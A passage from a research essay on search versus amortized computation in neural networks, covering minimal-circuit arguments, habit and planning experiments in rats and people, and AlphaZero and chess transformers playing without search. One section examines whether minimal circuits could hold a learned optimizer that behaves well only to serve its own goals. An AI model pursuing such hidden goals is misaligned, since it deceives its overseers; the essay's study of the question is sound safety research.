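where L(p) is the length of a solution p in bits, N is now the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that p's errors cost. The length is a one-off charge, while the errors cost more with every example. They tested this on images of digits that a network had to sort into low and high. The network could use the colour, a simple but unreliable clue, or the shape of the digit, or a watermark that was informative only to a network that had memorised many patterns. As the data increased, the trained networks changed the features they used in line with the theory.

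In the earlier example, the theory can favour the million-bit policy over the 1,000-bit search if the policy predicts slightly better. An advantage of 0.001 bits per example would offset the policy's extra 999,000 bits after 999 million examples, and large language models train on trillions of tokens. But if the two are equally accurate, the theory favours the search regardless of the number of examples. Compactness matters most when data is scarce or the competing solutions predict about equally well.

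There is also no settled measure of simplicity for neural networks. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that popular measures based on the parameters can differ between two sets of parameters that produce the same function. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that the strength of the bias toward simple functions depends on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

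Even a compact and accurate search algorithm might be hard for gradient descent to find. Hubinger and colleagues observe that training improves a network in small steps, and that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. Generating moves doesn't help a network that can't yet judge them, while each new heuristic can help by itself.

### Whether a speed penalty rules search out

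If short programs tend to be searches, penalizing computation might prevent learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem (the loop-free arrangement of logic gates with the fewest gates) is never a learned optimizer. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised a related problem in *Open question*, asking whether minimal circuits could contain a system that predicts well only to serve its own goals. The reason to hope they could not was that such a system uses computation to work out how to behave, and the smallest circuit has no unnecessary gates.

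*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a later post, argues that the hope fails when the task itself requires learning. Suppose the task is to classify a new image each time, using a new set of labelled examples. A circuit that stored an answer for every possible set would grow with the number of sets, while one that learned from the examples would stay the same size. If storage takes 1,000 gates per set and the learner takes a million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 1,000 sets. The smallest circuit for the whole task would then search for a good model and run it.

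The formal part of the post joins many tasks into one. The combined task starts by picking one at random, and no action leads from one task to another, so the expected score equals the average score over the tasks. The smallest circuit for the set is therefore also the smallest for the combined task. If its internal learning finds a harmful model on even one task, a minimal circuit has produced harmful behaviour. The penalty kept the circuit that does the learning small but did not limit the size of the models it finds.

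This shows that a speed penalty alone cannot rule out learned optimizers if learning takes the least computation of any way to solve some natural set of tasks. One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses this assumption about learning, or any property of deception. It shows only that if minimal circuits have a problem on a set of tasks, they also have it on a single task. The author agreed that the proof was more general, but said the story about learning gives a reason to think the proof's premises could hold.

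Another commenter doubted the story, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognises images directly. Such a program would be faster if they had it, and a search for the smallest circuit might find it. The author replied that there are so many bowl-shaped functions that something like gradient descent is probably the fastest method for finding the lowest point of all of them. The commenter accepted that a table of answers would be slower in that case, but still expected the fastest solution to consist of very good heuristics.

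A transformer's forward pass limits a circuit's depth, which is different from limiting its number of gates. A small circuit can be deep if each gate needs the output of the one before. The smallest circuit for a task could be a learner that takes 1,000 rounds to find its model, which would be far too deep for a single forward pass.

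## The case that capable agents combine the two

An agent that always searches repeats the full computation even on its thousandth trip down the same corridor. But if someone blocks the corridor, an agent that only reacts can't plan a way around it. Animals and people seem to avoid both problems by planning on some occasions and acting from habit on others. On this view, an agent with limited computation should plan when the likely improvement in its choice justifies the extra computation, and otherwise act from stored values.

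Psychologists have spent decades looking for signs of both kinds of control in behaviour. The two are easiest to tell apart after circumstances change because, according to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a model-free learner can't correct its stored values until it has experienced the results of the change.

### Rats and unwanted food

The classic test is *outcome devaluation*. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then take the rat away from the lever and make the food unattractive, either by pairing it with something unpleasant so that the rat comes to dislike the taste, or by letting the rat eat its fill. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food, and count the presses.

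The lever has to stop delivering food because the rat would otherwise taste it after each press, and even a pure creature of habit would soon press less. The reason lies in how stored values change. A simple model-free learner updates the value V of pressing after each press by

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is the reward that followed and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If V is 1 at the end of training, it is still 1 when the rat returns to the lever, because the rat has not pressed since the food lost its appeal. A planner instead multiplies the chance that pressing brings food by what the food is worth now, and gets 0 at once. During the test r is 0, so with α = 0.1 the stored value drops to 0.9 after one press and below a half after seven. This decline happens in every rat, so experimenters compare the results with those of rats that still like the food.

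The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did the best-known early experiments. Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less once they disliked the food, but rats with extended training kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) credits the effect of longer training to Adams and cites many replications. But it also notes that when an animal can choose between two actions with equally attractive results, its behaviour stays sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

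The most influential explanation, according to *Hierarchical Action Control*, is that the rat learns two associations in parallel, one between the lever and pressing and the other between pressing and food. The association with food controls behaviour at first, but the one between lever and pressing grows stronger with practice until it takes over. This describes the shift without explaining why a brain would work that way, and *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* still says the shift is not fully understood.

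### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests for planning on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a green screen 70 percent of the time and a blue one 30 percent, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

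The informative trials are those where the chosen symbol leads to its less likely screen. Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A came before a reward. A planner shifts towards B, because the blue screen now looks better and B leads there 70% of the time, compared with 30% for A. If the win raises the estimated value of the best blue option by 0.1, the value of B rises by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the value of A by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

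| Last trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both patterns. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, which points to model-free learning, but the effect depended on which screen had appeared, which points to planning. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each first-stage action the value

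Q = w · Q(model-based) + (1 − w) · Q(model-free),

where w is the weight on planning. The median weights were 39 percent for planning and 61 percent for model-free values.

Daw and colleagues scanned participants' brains during the task. They looked at the ventral striatum, where activity tracks the gap between expected and received reward, and predicted that this signal would depend only on model-free values. It reflected both model-free and model-based values, and the model-based contribution was larger in people whose choices showed more planning. This suggests that the brain combines the two kinds of value early on, instead of running two separate systems and choosing between them at the end.

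### Whether planning pays in the task

If people plan when it is worthwhile, a task that measures planning should reward planning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) simulated thousands of learners on the two-step task and found that those who planned more earned almost no extra reward.

They traced this to five features of the design. The chances of winning all lie between 25 and 75 percent, so two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average. The chances drift so slowly that trial and error can track them. A planner's first choice leads to the wrong screen 30 percent of the time. Each screen has two options, so both screens usually contain a decent one. A single win or loss is weak evidence of an option's odds. Changing any one of these features barely helped in the simulations, but changing all five gave planning a clear advantage.

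In the new version, people choose between two spaceships, each of which always flies to its own planet, where an alien gives them between −4 and +5 points. There are two such pairs of spaceships, and both serve the same two planets. A planner who finds a rich planet with one pair will also go there with the other, whereas a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. About 200 people played each version online. The median weight on planning was 0.48 in the new task and 0.27 in the original. In the new task, the fitted reward rose from 0.58 for someone who never planned to 1.25 for someone who always did, while in the original it rose only from 0.52 to 0.525.

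This fits the idea that people plan more when planning brings more reward. However, Kool and colleagues point out that the new task also had deterministic transitions and negative points, and either could have prompted more planning without people weighing its benefits against the effort. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) examined whether people can learn from their environment which strategy to use, and concluded that the environment's demands do guide the choice. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found from people's computer mouse movements that they could know a task's structure and still not use it to plan their choices.

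### Whether apparent habit is mistaken planning

A more basic objection to the two-step results is that someone who plans with a wrong idea of the task can look like someone who partly relies on habit. Feher da Silva and Hare showed this in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), using simulated agents that planned every choice. One kind of agent learned quickly after the usual screen appeared (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after the unusual one (0.2), as a person might if they dismissed unusual screens as flukes.

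If the best option on each screen has a value of 0.5, a win on the usual screen raises that value to 0.9, which increases the chosen symbol's value relative to the other's by (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.16. A win on the unusual screen raises the value only to 0.6, which favours the other symbol by 0.04. These effects would cancel out if the learning rates were equal. Because they don't cancel here, winning makes the agent more likely on average to repeat its choice, which is the standard sign of habit. The usual analysis therefore wrongly classified these agents as a mixture.

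Feher da Silva and Hare also explained the task better, through a story about magic carpets or spaceships that gave a reason for the unusual transitions. The median weights on planning rose to 0.76 and 0.79. In a later post, also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they explain that they had set out to study habits and had not expected the story to remove the evidence for them. They had rewritten the instructions because an earlier version of the task produced negative effects of reward, which neither strategy could explain. Their published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), concludes that well-instructed people show little, if any, simple model-free influence, and that a plain division into model-free and model-based learning cannot account for behaviour in this task.

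Their result may not settle the question. When other psychologists repeated the magic-carpet version with 59 people, the choices again looked like a mixture, and excluding people who had misunderstood the instructions made no meaningful difference. The opposite error is also possible. In Kool and colleagues' simulations of the new task, a purely model-free learner often returned to a rich planet from the other pair of spaceships because it had separately learned that this route led to high rewards.

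The story versions kept the original payoffs, so people who planned heavily in them gained almost nothing by doing so. This does not fit well with the idea that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefit afresh in each task. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may instead rely on how much planning usually helps in everyday life. Planning one step ahead between two symbols also takes little effort, so even a small expected benefit could justify it. The two-step task is therefore weak evidence about how much people rely on habit when planning takes a lot of effort. The devaluation experiments are better evidence that stored values can control behaviour at all.

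### Rules for switching

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain follows whichever system, habit or planning, is less uncertain about the value of an action. After little training, planning is more reliable because it uses a model that can combine everything the animal has seen, while habits are based on only a few rewards. After long training, the stored values behind habits have settled, and errors from simulating several steps can make planning less reliable. This explains why habits appear late in training. However, the rule compares only reliability and does not separately account for the time planning takes.

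Keramati and colleagues added that charge. In their model, the habit system stores a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each, instead of one number. Let Q(a) be the average of that range for action a, let a₁ be the action with the highest average and a₂ the runner-up. Finding out that the true value of a is x improves the choice only if it changes which action is best, so the gain is

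- Q(a₂) − x, if a is a₁ and x is below Q(a₂);
- x − Q(a₁), if a is any other action and x is above Q(a₁);
- 0 in all other cases.

The average gain over all possible x is the *value of perfect information*, VPI(a). The cost of finding out is the reward the animal could have earned in the meantime, which is its average reward per second, R, multiplied by the deliberation time, τ. The animal should plan about action a if

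VPI(a) > R × τ.

A rat at a fork has learned that turning left is worth 4, 5 or 6 food pellets with equal probability, and that turning right is worth 1, 4 or 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the rat turns left by habit. Thinking about the right-hand path would change its choice only if the true value were 7. This has a probability of one third and would gain the rat 2 pellets, so VPI(right) = 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. Thinking about the left-hand path would gain nothing, because even its lowest value, 4, equals the average for right.

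If the rat usually gets 0.1 pellets a second and deliberation takes 3 seconds, it forgoes 0.3 pellets by thinking. That is less than the average gain of 0.67 pellets, so the rat should think about the right-hand path and use the stored value for the left. On average it will get (1/3 × 7) + (2/3 × 5) = 5.67 pellets, or 5.37 after subtracting those 0.3, compared with 5 from habit. If it usually got 0.3 pellets a second, it would forgo 0.9 pellets during the same pause and should just turn left.

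Long training narrows the ranges. Once the right-hand path can only be worth 3, 4 or 5, no discovery about it would change the choice, and VPI(right) falls to 0. If an experimenter now spoils the food on the left, the stored ranges don't change, so the rule still gives the rat no reason to think. The rat keeps turning left until bad results correct the stored values. This matches the behavior of the overtrained rats at the lever.

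The rule also explains the exception for equally attractive options. If both paths are worth 4, 5 or 6 pellets, checking one of them gains a pellet in the third of cases where it turns out to be worth 6. The VPI is therefore about 0.33, just above the cost of 0.3, and more training won't lower it as long as the two ranges keep overlapping this much.

Rats in mazes give some direct support. At a fork they often pause and turn their heads from one path to the other, as if sampling the options, and they do this much less after extensive training. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes an experiment in which people had 600 milliseconds to make each response. Habits grew stronger with repetition, but the modelling suggested that at least half of the participants adjusted a habit's influence according to whether it suited the current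 goal, even with so little time to plan.

Two assumptions limit Keramati and colleagues' rule. The first is that planning gives perfect information, which they admit is sometimes false, for example when the experimenter suddenly reverses which option is rewarded. The second is that estimating the value of information takes much less computation than planning. The rule can also miss good reasons to plan, because its estimate uses only stored values. Telling a person that the food on the left has gone bad would not change the stored ranges, so the rule would give no new reason to deliberate.

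### Designs between habit and full search

An agent doesn't have to choose between a complete plan and no plan. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe a scheme called "plan-until-habit", which they attribute to both people and machines. The agent simulates a few steps and then uses the stored value of the situation it has reached in place of everything that would follow. For a plan of d steps, the estimated value is

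r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(d−1) r_d + γ^d V(s_d),

where r₁ to r_d are the predicted rewards, V(s_d) is the stored value of the situation at the end, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

With three options per step, a ten-step search has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 end points and a two-step search has only 9. Stopping early lets errors in the stored values affect the plan, although discounting shrinks them. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 in V changes the estimate by 8.1 after two steps and by 5.9 after five. An agent that looks two steps ahead will notice spoiled food two steps away but not five, unless something has updated the stored values in between. Sezener and colleagues used the value of information to decide which branches to extend and when to stop, so the agent searches deeper only where this is likely to improve its choice enough to justify the delay.

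The *successor representation* divides the work differently. Instead of storing how good each situation is, the agent stores which situations usually follow from it. Let M(s, s′) be the expected number of future visits to situation s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and let R(s′) be the reward in s′. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), summed over all s′.

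A commuter with a day off might have learned that the red train ends up at the beach and the blue train at the museum. If the beach is worth 8 and the museum 5, the red train is better. When rain cuts the value of the beach to 1, the commuter can switch to the blue train immediately, without imagining the journey stop by stop. But if the railway swaps the two destinations, the commuter's stored predictions are wrong, and the commuter will take the wrong train until those predictions change.

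An agent that uses a successor representation adapts to new rewards but not to new sequences of events, so its mistakes follow a recognisable pattern. Momennejad (2017) reports evidence of this difference in two studies of people. The successor representation also complicates the devaluation test, because an animal that used one would stop pressing for spoiled food without searching through possible futures. For 1,000 situations, the method needs memory for up to a million predictions, while a table of values needs memory for 1,000 values. The predictions hold only while the agent keeps behaving roughly as it did when it learned them.

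An agent can also plan with habits as the building blocks. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker for whom putting the teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea have merged into one action, "make tea". The drinker decides whether to make tea, and the steps then follow automatically. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) reports evidence from a two-stage task that a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and whole habitual sequences. Planning with whole sequences can greatly reduce the number of possible plans. Six steps with three options each make 729 plans, but choosing twice from three ready-made three-step sequences makes only 9. However, an automatic sequence may continue after circumstances have changed, such as when the teapot is already full.

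### The forecast of a mostly amortized hybrid

Millidge expects advanced AI to combine search with amortized computation and to rely mostly on amortized computation, because it needs much less compute to run and because people seem to work this way, though he says he is highly uncertain. His doubts about search on its own come from reinforcement learning, where planning does well in narrow settings with known rules, such as board games, but does poorly when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a large part or when the agent sees only some of what matters.

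Most AI systems that search are already hybrids like AlphaZero, in which learned networks propose options for the search and score them. The designers fix these roles in advance. Millidge contrasts this with people, who can shift between habit and planning depending on how new the task is and how much else they are thinking about.

Millidge thinks a mostly amortized system would be easier to handle safely, partly because developers could shape it through the choice of data as well as the reward. One commenter doubted that systems would stay mostly amortized, because people's reasons for building very capable AI are also reasons to make it search more. Another commenter described an agent in which a search program uses a language model to propose a few broad steps, predicts and compares their results, and then plans each chosen step in more detail.

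That design shows why calling an agent "mostly amortized" can mislead. With five suggestions at each of four steps, the search program would compare 5⁴ = 625 plans. Nearly all the computation would go into the network that writes the suggestions and predicts their results, and very little into comparing the scores. Yet the comparison would determine what the agent does, so a small share of the computation can have a large influence on which outcomes an agent pursues. We therefore can't infer from Millidge's forecast about computing requirements how strongly such an agent would aim at a goal.

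### Limits of the comparison with brains

A rat at a fork can pause for three seconds over a hard choice and not pause at all over an easy one. A neural network's forward pass has a fixed length, so a rule that weighs better information against delay can only control how many passes the system makes or whether it calls a separate search program.

Rats tend to start by acting with the outcome in mind and form habits through practice, whereas developers usually train a network's policy first and add search or written reasoning later. A rat's stored values also keep changing with experience. Most networks' parameters stay fixed after release, so repeating the same deliberation doesn't form a habit unless someone trains the network on the results.

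The brain evidence isn't a direct guide to what to look for inside a network either. Daw and colleagues found the two kinds of value mixed in one region, and Hare and Feher da Silva argue that people use many different learning models that two simple categories don't capture. Devaluation is easier to apply to a network, because it requires only changing what an outcome is worth and recording what the system does next.

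## How much strength game-playing networks keep without tree search

In game programs like AlphaZero, the network and the search are separate, so researchers can switch off the search, let the network's learned policy choose the moves and measure how much worse the program plays. They measure strength in Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 percent of the time. Ratings are relative to a pool of opponents, so ratings from different pools can't be compared directly.

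### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules and from games against itself. AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

The program has one network with two outputs. For a position s, the policy output gives each move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to examine the position in more depth. It works in rounds called simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows a line of moves. At every position on the way, the simulation takes the move a with the highest total of

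Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result so far after move a, and P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move. N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have tried the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c sets how much the search explores. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used this form with c = 1.5.

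Suppose that after 100 visits to a position, a move that wins a pawn has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average result of 0.10, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A quieter move has a probability of 0.2, 15 visits and an average of 0.05. Their totals are 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.211 and 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/16 = 0.238. The next simulation tries the quieter move, despite its slightly worse average, because the search has visited it much less.

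When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it once. It then averages the resulting value into the estimate for every move along the path, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the opponent has a strong reply to the pawn capture, the average for that move falls and later simulations mostly try other moves. After 800 simulations, the capture might have 120 visits and the quieter move 640. The program chooses its move according to these counts.

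After the game, the program trains the network on each position. Let π(a) be the share of visits that went to move a, and let z be 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaGo Zero adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²,

where p(a) and v are the network's two outputs and k is a small constant. The first term corrects the value output, and the last discourages large parameters. The middle term moves the policy output towards the visit shares, so in the example the network learns to give the capture 15 percent instead of 60, and the quieter move 80 percent instead of 20. The next games use the updated network, whose better first guesses make the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network something better to learn from.

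In amortized optimization terms, the search supplies the solved cases and the network learns to produce similar answers in one pass. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that copies the AlphaZero design, trains its network's two outputs in the same way, on search visit counts and final game results.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

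Silver and colleagues trained their final version of AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days, on 29 million games against itself. They entered it in a tournament twice, once with five seconds of search per move and once as a network that always played its most probable move. The full program had a rating of 5,185 and the network alone had 3,055. Taken at face value, this gap of 2,130 points means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

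The network was still a strong player without tree search. Its rating was only 89 points below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and used tree search on 176 graphics processors.

Part of the gap may come from a difference in search time between training and tournament games. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds, or 1,600 simulations, on each move of its training games. If the final version used a similar search time in training, its tournament searches were much longer than the ones its network was trained to predict.

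### A chess network trained on an engine's judgements

The networks in game programs are designed to work with a search, which needs fast evaluations, so testing them alone may not show how well a network can play without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks at DeepMind specifically to play chess without search.

"Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers: A Case Study on Chess" used 10 million human games from the website Lichess, with about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on search, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days, or 24 years. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters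 and 16 layers, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The network can't play mainly from memory, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33 percent of which started from a position in that data. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right, and the network solved 95.4 percent of them.

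In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, each pair of programs played 400 games. The programs included two versions each of AlphaZero and Leela, one with a search of 400 simulations and one without search.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6 |
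| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0 |

The transformer was 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from, so it would score about 9 percent of the points in a match against it. Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. The comparisons within AlphaZero and within Leela are the most reliable, because only the method of choosing a move changes. The transformer was trained differently from both and takes only the current position as input, while the other two also take earlier moves.

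Smaller experiments in the same study tested what might limit the transformer. With the number of parameters fixed, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of a set of 1,000 puzzles. Adding serial steps beyond 16 layers did not help, although the deeper networks also had to be narrower. Better training estimates did not help much either, as networks trained on estimates from half a second of search solved 83.3 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for the usual 50 milliseconds. The networks in these experiments had about 9 million parameters, and a larger one might benefit more from extra depth or better estimates.

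### The search that remains

The "value only" programs in the table do a small explicit search. For each legal move, of which there are about 30, they use the rules to find the resulting position and run the network on it. They then choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a search one move deep. This step raised AlphaZero's rating by 215 points and Leela's by 126.

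The DeepMind transformer is a borderline case. The program gives the network a move but not the resulting position, so the network has to work out the consequences itself, but the program still compares scores for every legal move. Only the "policy only" programs choose a move in one forward pass.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass. With 40 million training examples for each method, it finished about 250 points behind both the network that scored moves and the one that scored resulting positions. They suspect that the main problem was the training data, which included only the best move and not how good the others were. Leela's policy, which learns from visit counts for all the moves, supports this explanation. It reaches 2292 in a single pass, about level with the 2299 that the transformer reaches by scoring every legal move.

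### Humans, bots and the "grandmaster" label

Against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. The researchers suggest three reasons for the gap. People often resign when they are clearly losing, but programs play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a won game. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do.

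Strong human players who reviewed the games found support for the last reason. In most of its losses to programs, the transformer made one tactical blunder that decided the game. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move. The reviewers described its style as aggressive and optimistic, with sacrifices that were difficult for people to answer even when a precise defence existed.

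Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, noting that online ratings are well above those from face-to-face tournaments and that nobody has tested these networks against people at slow time limits. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the label for a Leela network that plays from its policy alone, and reports that it beat a human player rated above 2100 by 5–0. A player only 200 points stronger would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time, so this match is weak evidence of grandmaster strength.

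Differences between rating pools also make it hard to say how far the transformer is from the best engines. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a rating list for chess programs had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. The transformer's 2299 comes from a different pool, so subtracting it from either rating would not give a meaningful gap.

### What the transformer gets wrong

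Some of the transformer's errors occur because it has no record of earlier positions. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network can't tell when a move would cause this. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that assigns a 50% chance of winning to any move that would complete a third repetition, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

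The transformer can also fail to finish games it is winning easily. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it would take three moves or five. When several moves tie for best, the program may keep switching between winning plans and never complete one. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move whenever it and the network both gave all five top moves a chance of winning above 99 percent. Because Stockfish is a search engine and helped finish some of the won games, the published ratings do not measure the network alone.

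The smallest transformer, with 9 million parameters, did much worse in unfamiliar positions. Its Lichess rating against programs was 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Fischer random chess, which has the same rules of movement but starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. Ruoss and colleagues did not give a search engine the same test, so we can't tell from the drop how much better search would have done.

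### Newer searchless networks

Leela's developers have since built stronger networks for play without search. Monroe and Chalmers designed the Chessformer, a transformer better suited to how chess pieces move. A bishop, for example, may matter more to a square at the far end of its diagonal than to the square next to it. In their tests, the Chessformer reached a rating of 2347 when it chose moves with its policy and 2385 when it used its value output. The policy used about 30 times less computation per move than DeepMind's transformer.

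In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved the design and tested a version with 191 million parameters. Its policy reached an Elo rating of 2374 with 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, and its value output reached 2466 with 152 billion. DeepMind's transformer, whose rating of 2299 Monroe and colleagues used to fix their scale, needed 427 billion. The policy needs fewer operations mostly because it chooses a move in one pass instead of scoring about 20 moves separately. On the same rough scale, Leela with 400 simulations reached 2858 in the DeepMind tournament, almost 400 points above the best of these searchless players.

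The new network also improved the full engine. In 2,000-game matches with both engines using tree search, Monroe and colleagues found it 105 to 112 points stronger than an older Leela network. When the two networks played from their policies alone, the difference was 278 points. The conditions were not the same, but search seems to make up for some of a weak network's errors while still gaining from a better one. Improving the policy therefore only partly closes the gap between playing with and without search, because play with search improves too.

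Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove one possible cause of the gap. A network trained on visit counts learns which moves a search examined most, and these aren't always the best moves for a player that can't search. It also learns from positions in games between searching players, and a weaker player without search may seldom reach those positions. They continued training the Chessformer on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for results. The best of many settings gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3. This training lasted only 2,000 steps, so a longer run might achieve more, but the result gives little reason to think that the mismatch between training and searchless play explains a gap of hundreds of points.

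A version trained only on puzzles solved more of them (96.8 percent, up from 93.9), but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for games when judging how much skill a policy has kept. A puzzle always contains a winning move, and a network trained only to find such moves may well misplay quiet positions.

The original Chessformer makes more errors as solutions get longer. It found 99.9 percent of checkmates in one move, 98.8 percent in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. Longer mates require more correct moves in a row, which explains only part of the decline. After the right first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If those remaining positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network found the first move in 58.0 / 77.2 = 75 percent of mates in five, compared with 94 percent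 of mates in three by the same calculation. The first move therefore becomes harder to find as the mate gets further away, even though the network makes a fresh pass at every move.

### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the board game Hex to measure how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Hex players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using the AlphaZero loop with a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then tested saved versions of the 9 × 9 networks with searches of between 1 and 512 positions.

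Ten times more training compute allowed a program to keep the same strength with about 15 times less compute per move. This exchange continued down to a search of one position, which amounts to playing from the network's own output. Put as a formula, the runtime compute needed for a given strength is proportional to

(training compute)^(−1.18),

because 10^1.18 is about 15.

Suppose a program trained with 10¹⁵ operations needs to search 225 positions per move to reach a certain strength. With 10¹⁶ training operations it would need 15 positions, and with 10¹⁷ only one. If evaluating a position takes 10 million operations whichever network the program uses, the first step adds 9 × 10¹⁵ operations in training and saves 2.1 billion per move, so it takes about 4.3 million moves to save as many operations as it added. The second step adds ten times as many operations and saves only 14 evaluations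 per move, so it takes about 640 million moves. Each further step towards playing without search needs 150 times as many moves as the one before to make up for the extra training.

Jones had expected the same improvement in play to take much less compute at runtime than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across every position the program might meet. That is why saving one operation at runtime takes millions in training, even though the exchange looks nearly even when both amounts are expressed as multiples.

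The result may not carry over to harder games. The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on a 9 × 9 board, and Jones's best networks matched it. Perfect play limits how much a larger search can add, which makes the search easier to replace. The training needed for perfect play also rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column.

In chess, strength keeps rising as searches grow much larger. Braun trained a small network of 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested it against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits.

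| Searches per move | Elo against Stockfish 13 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

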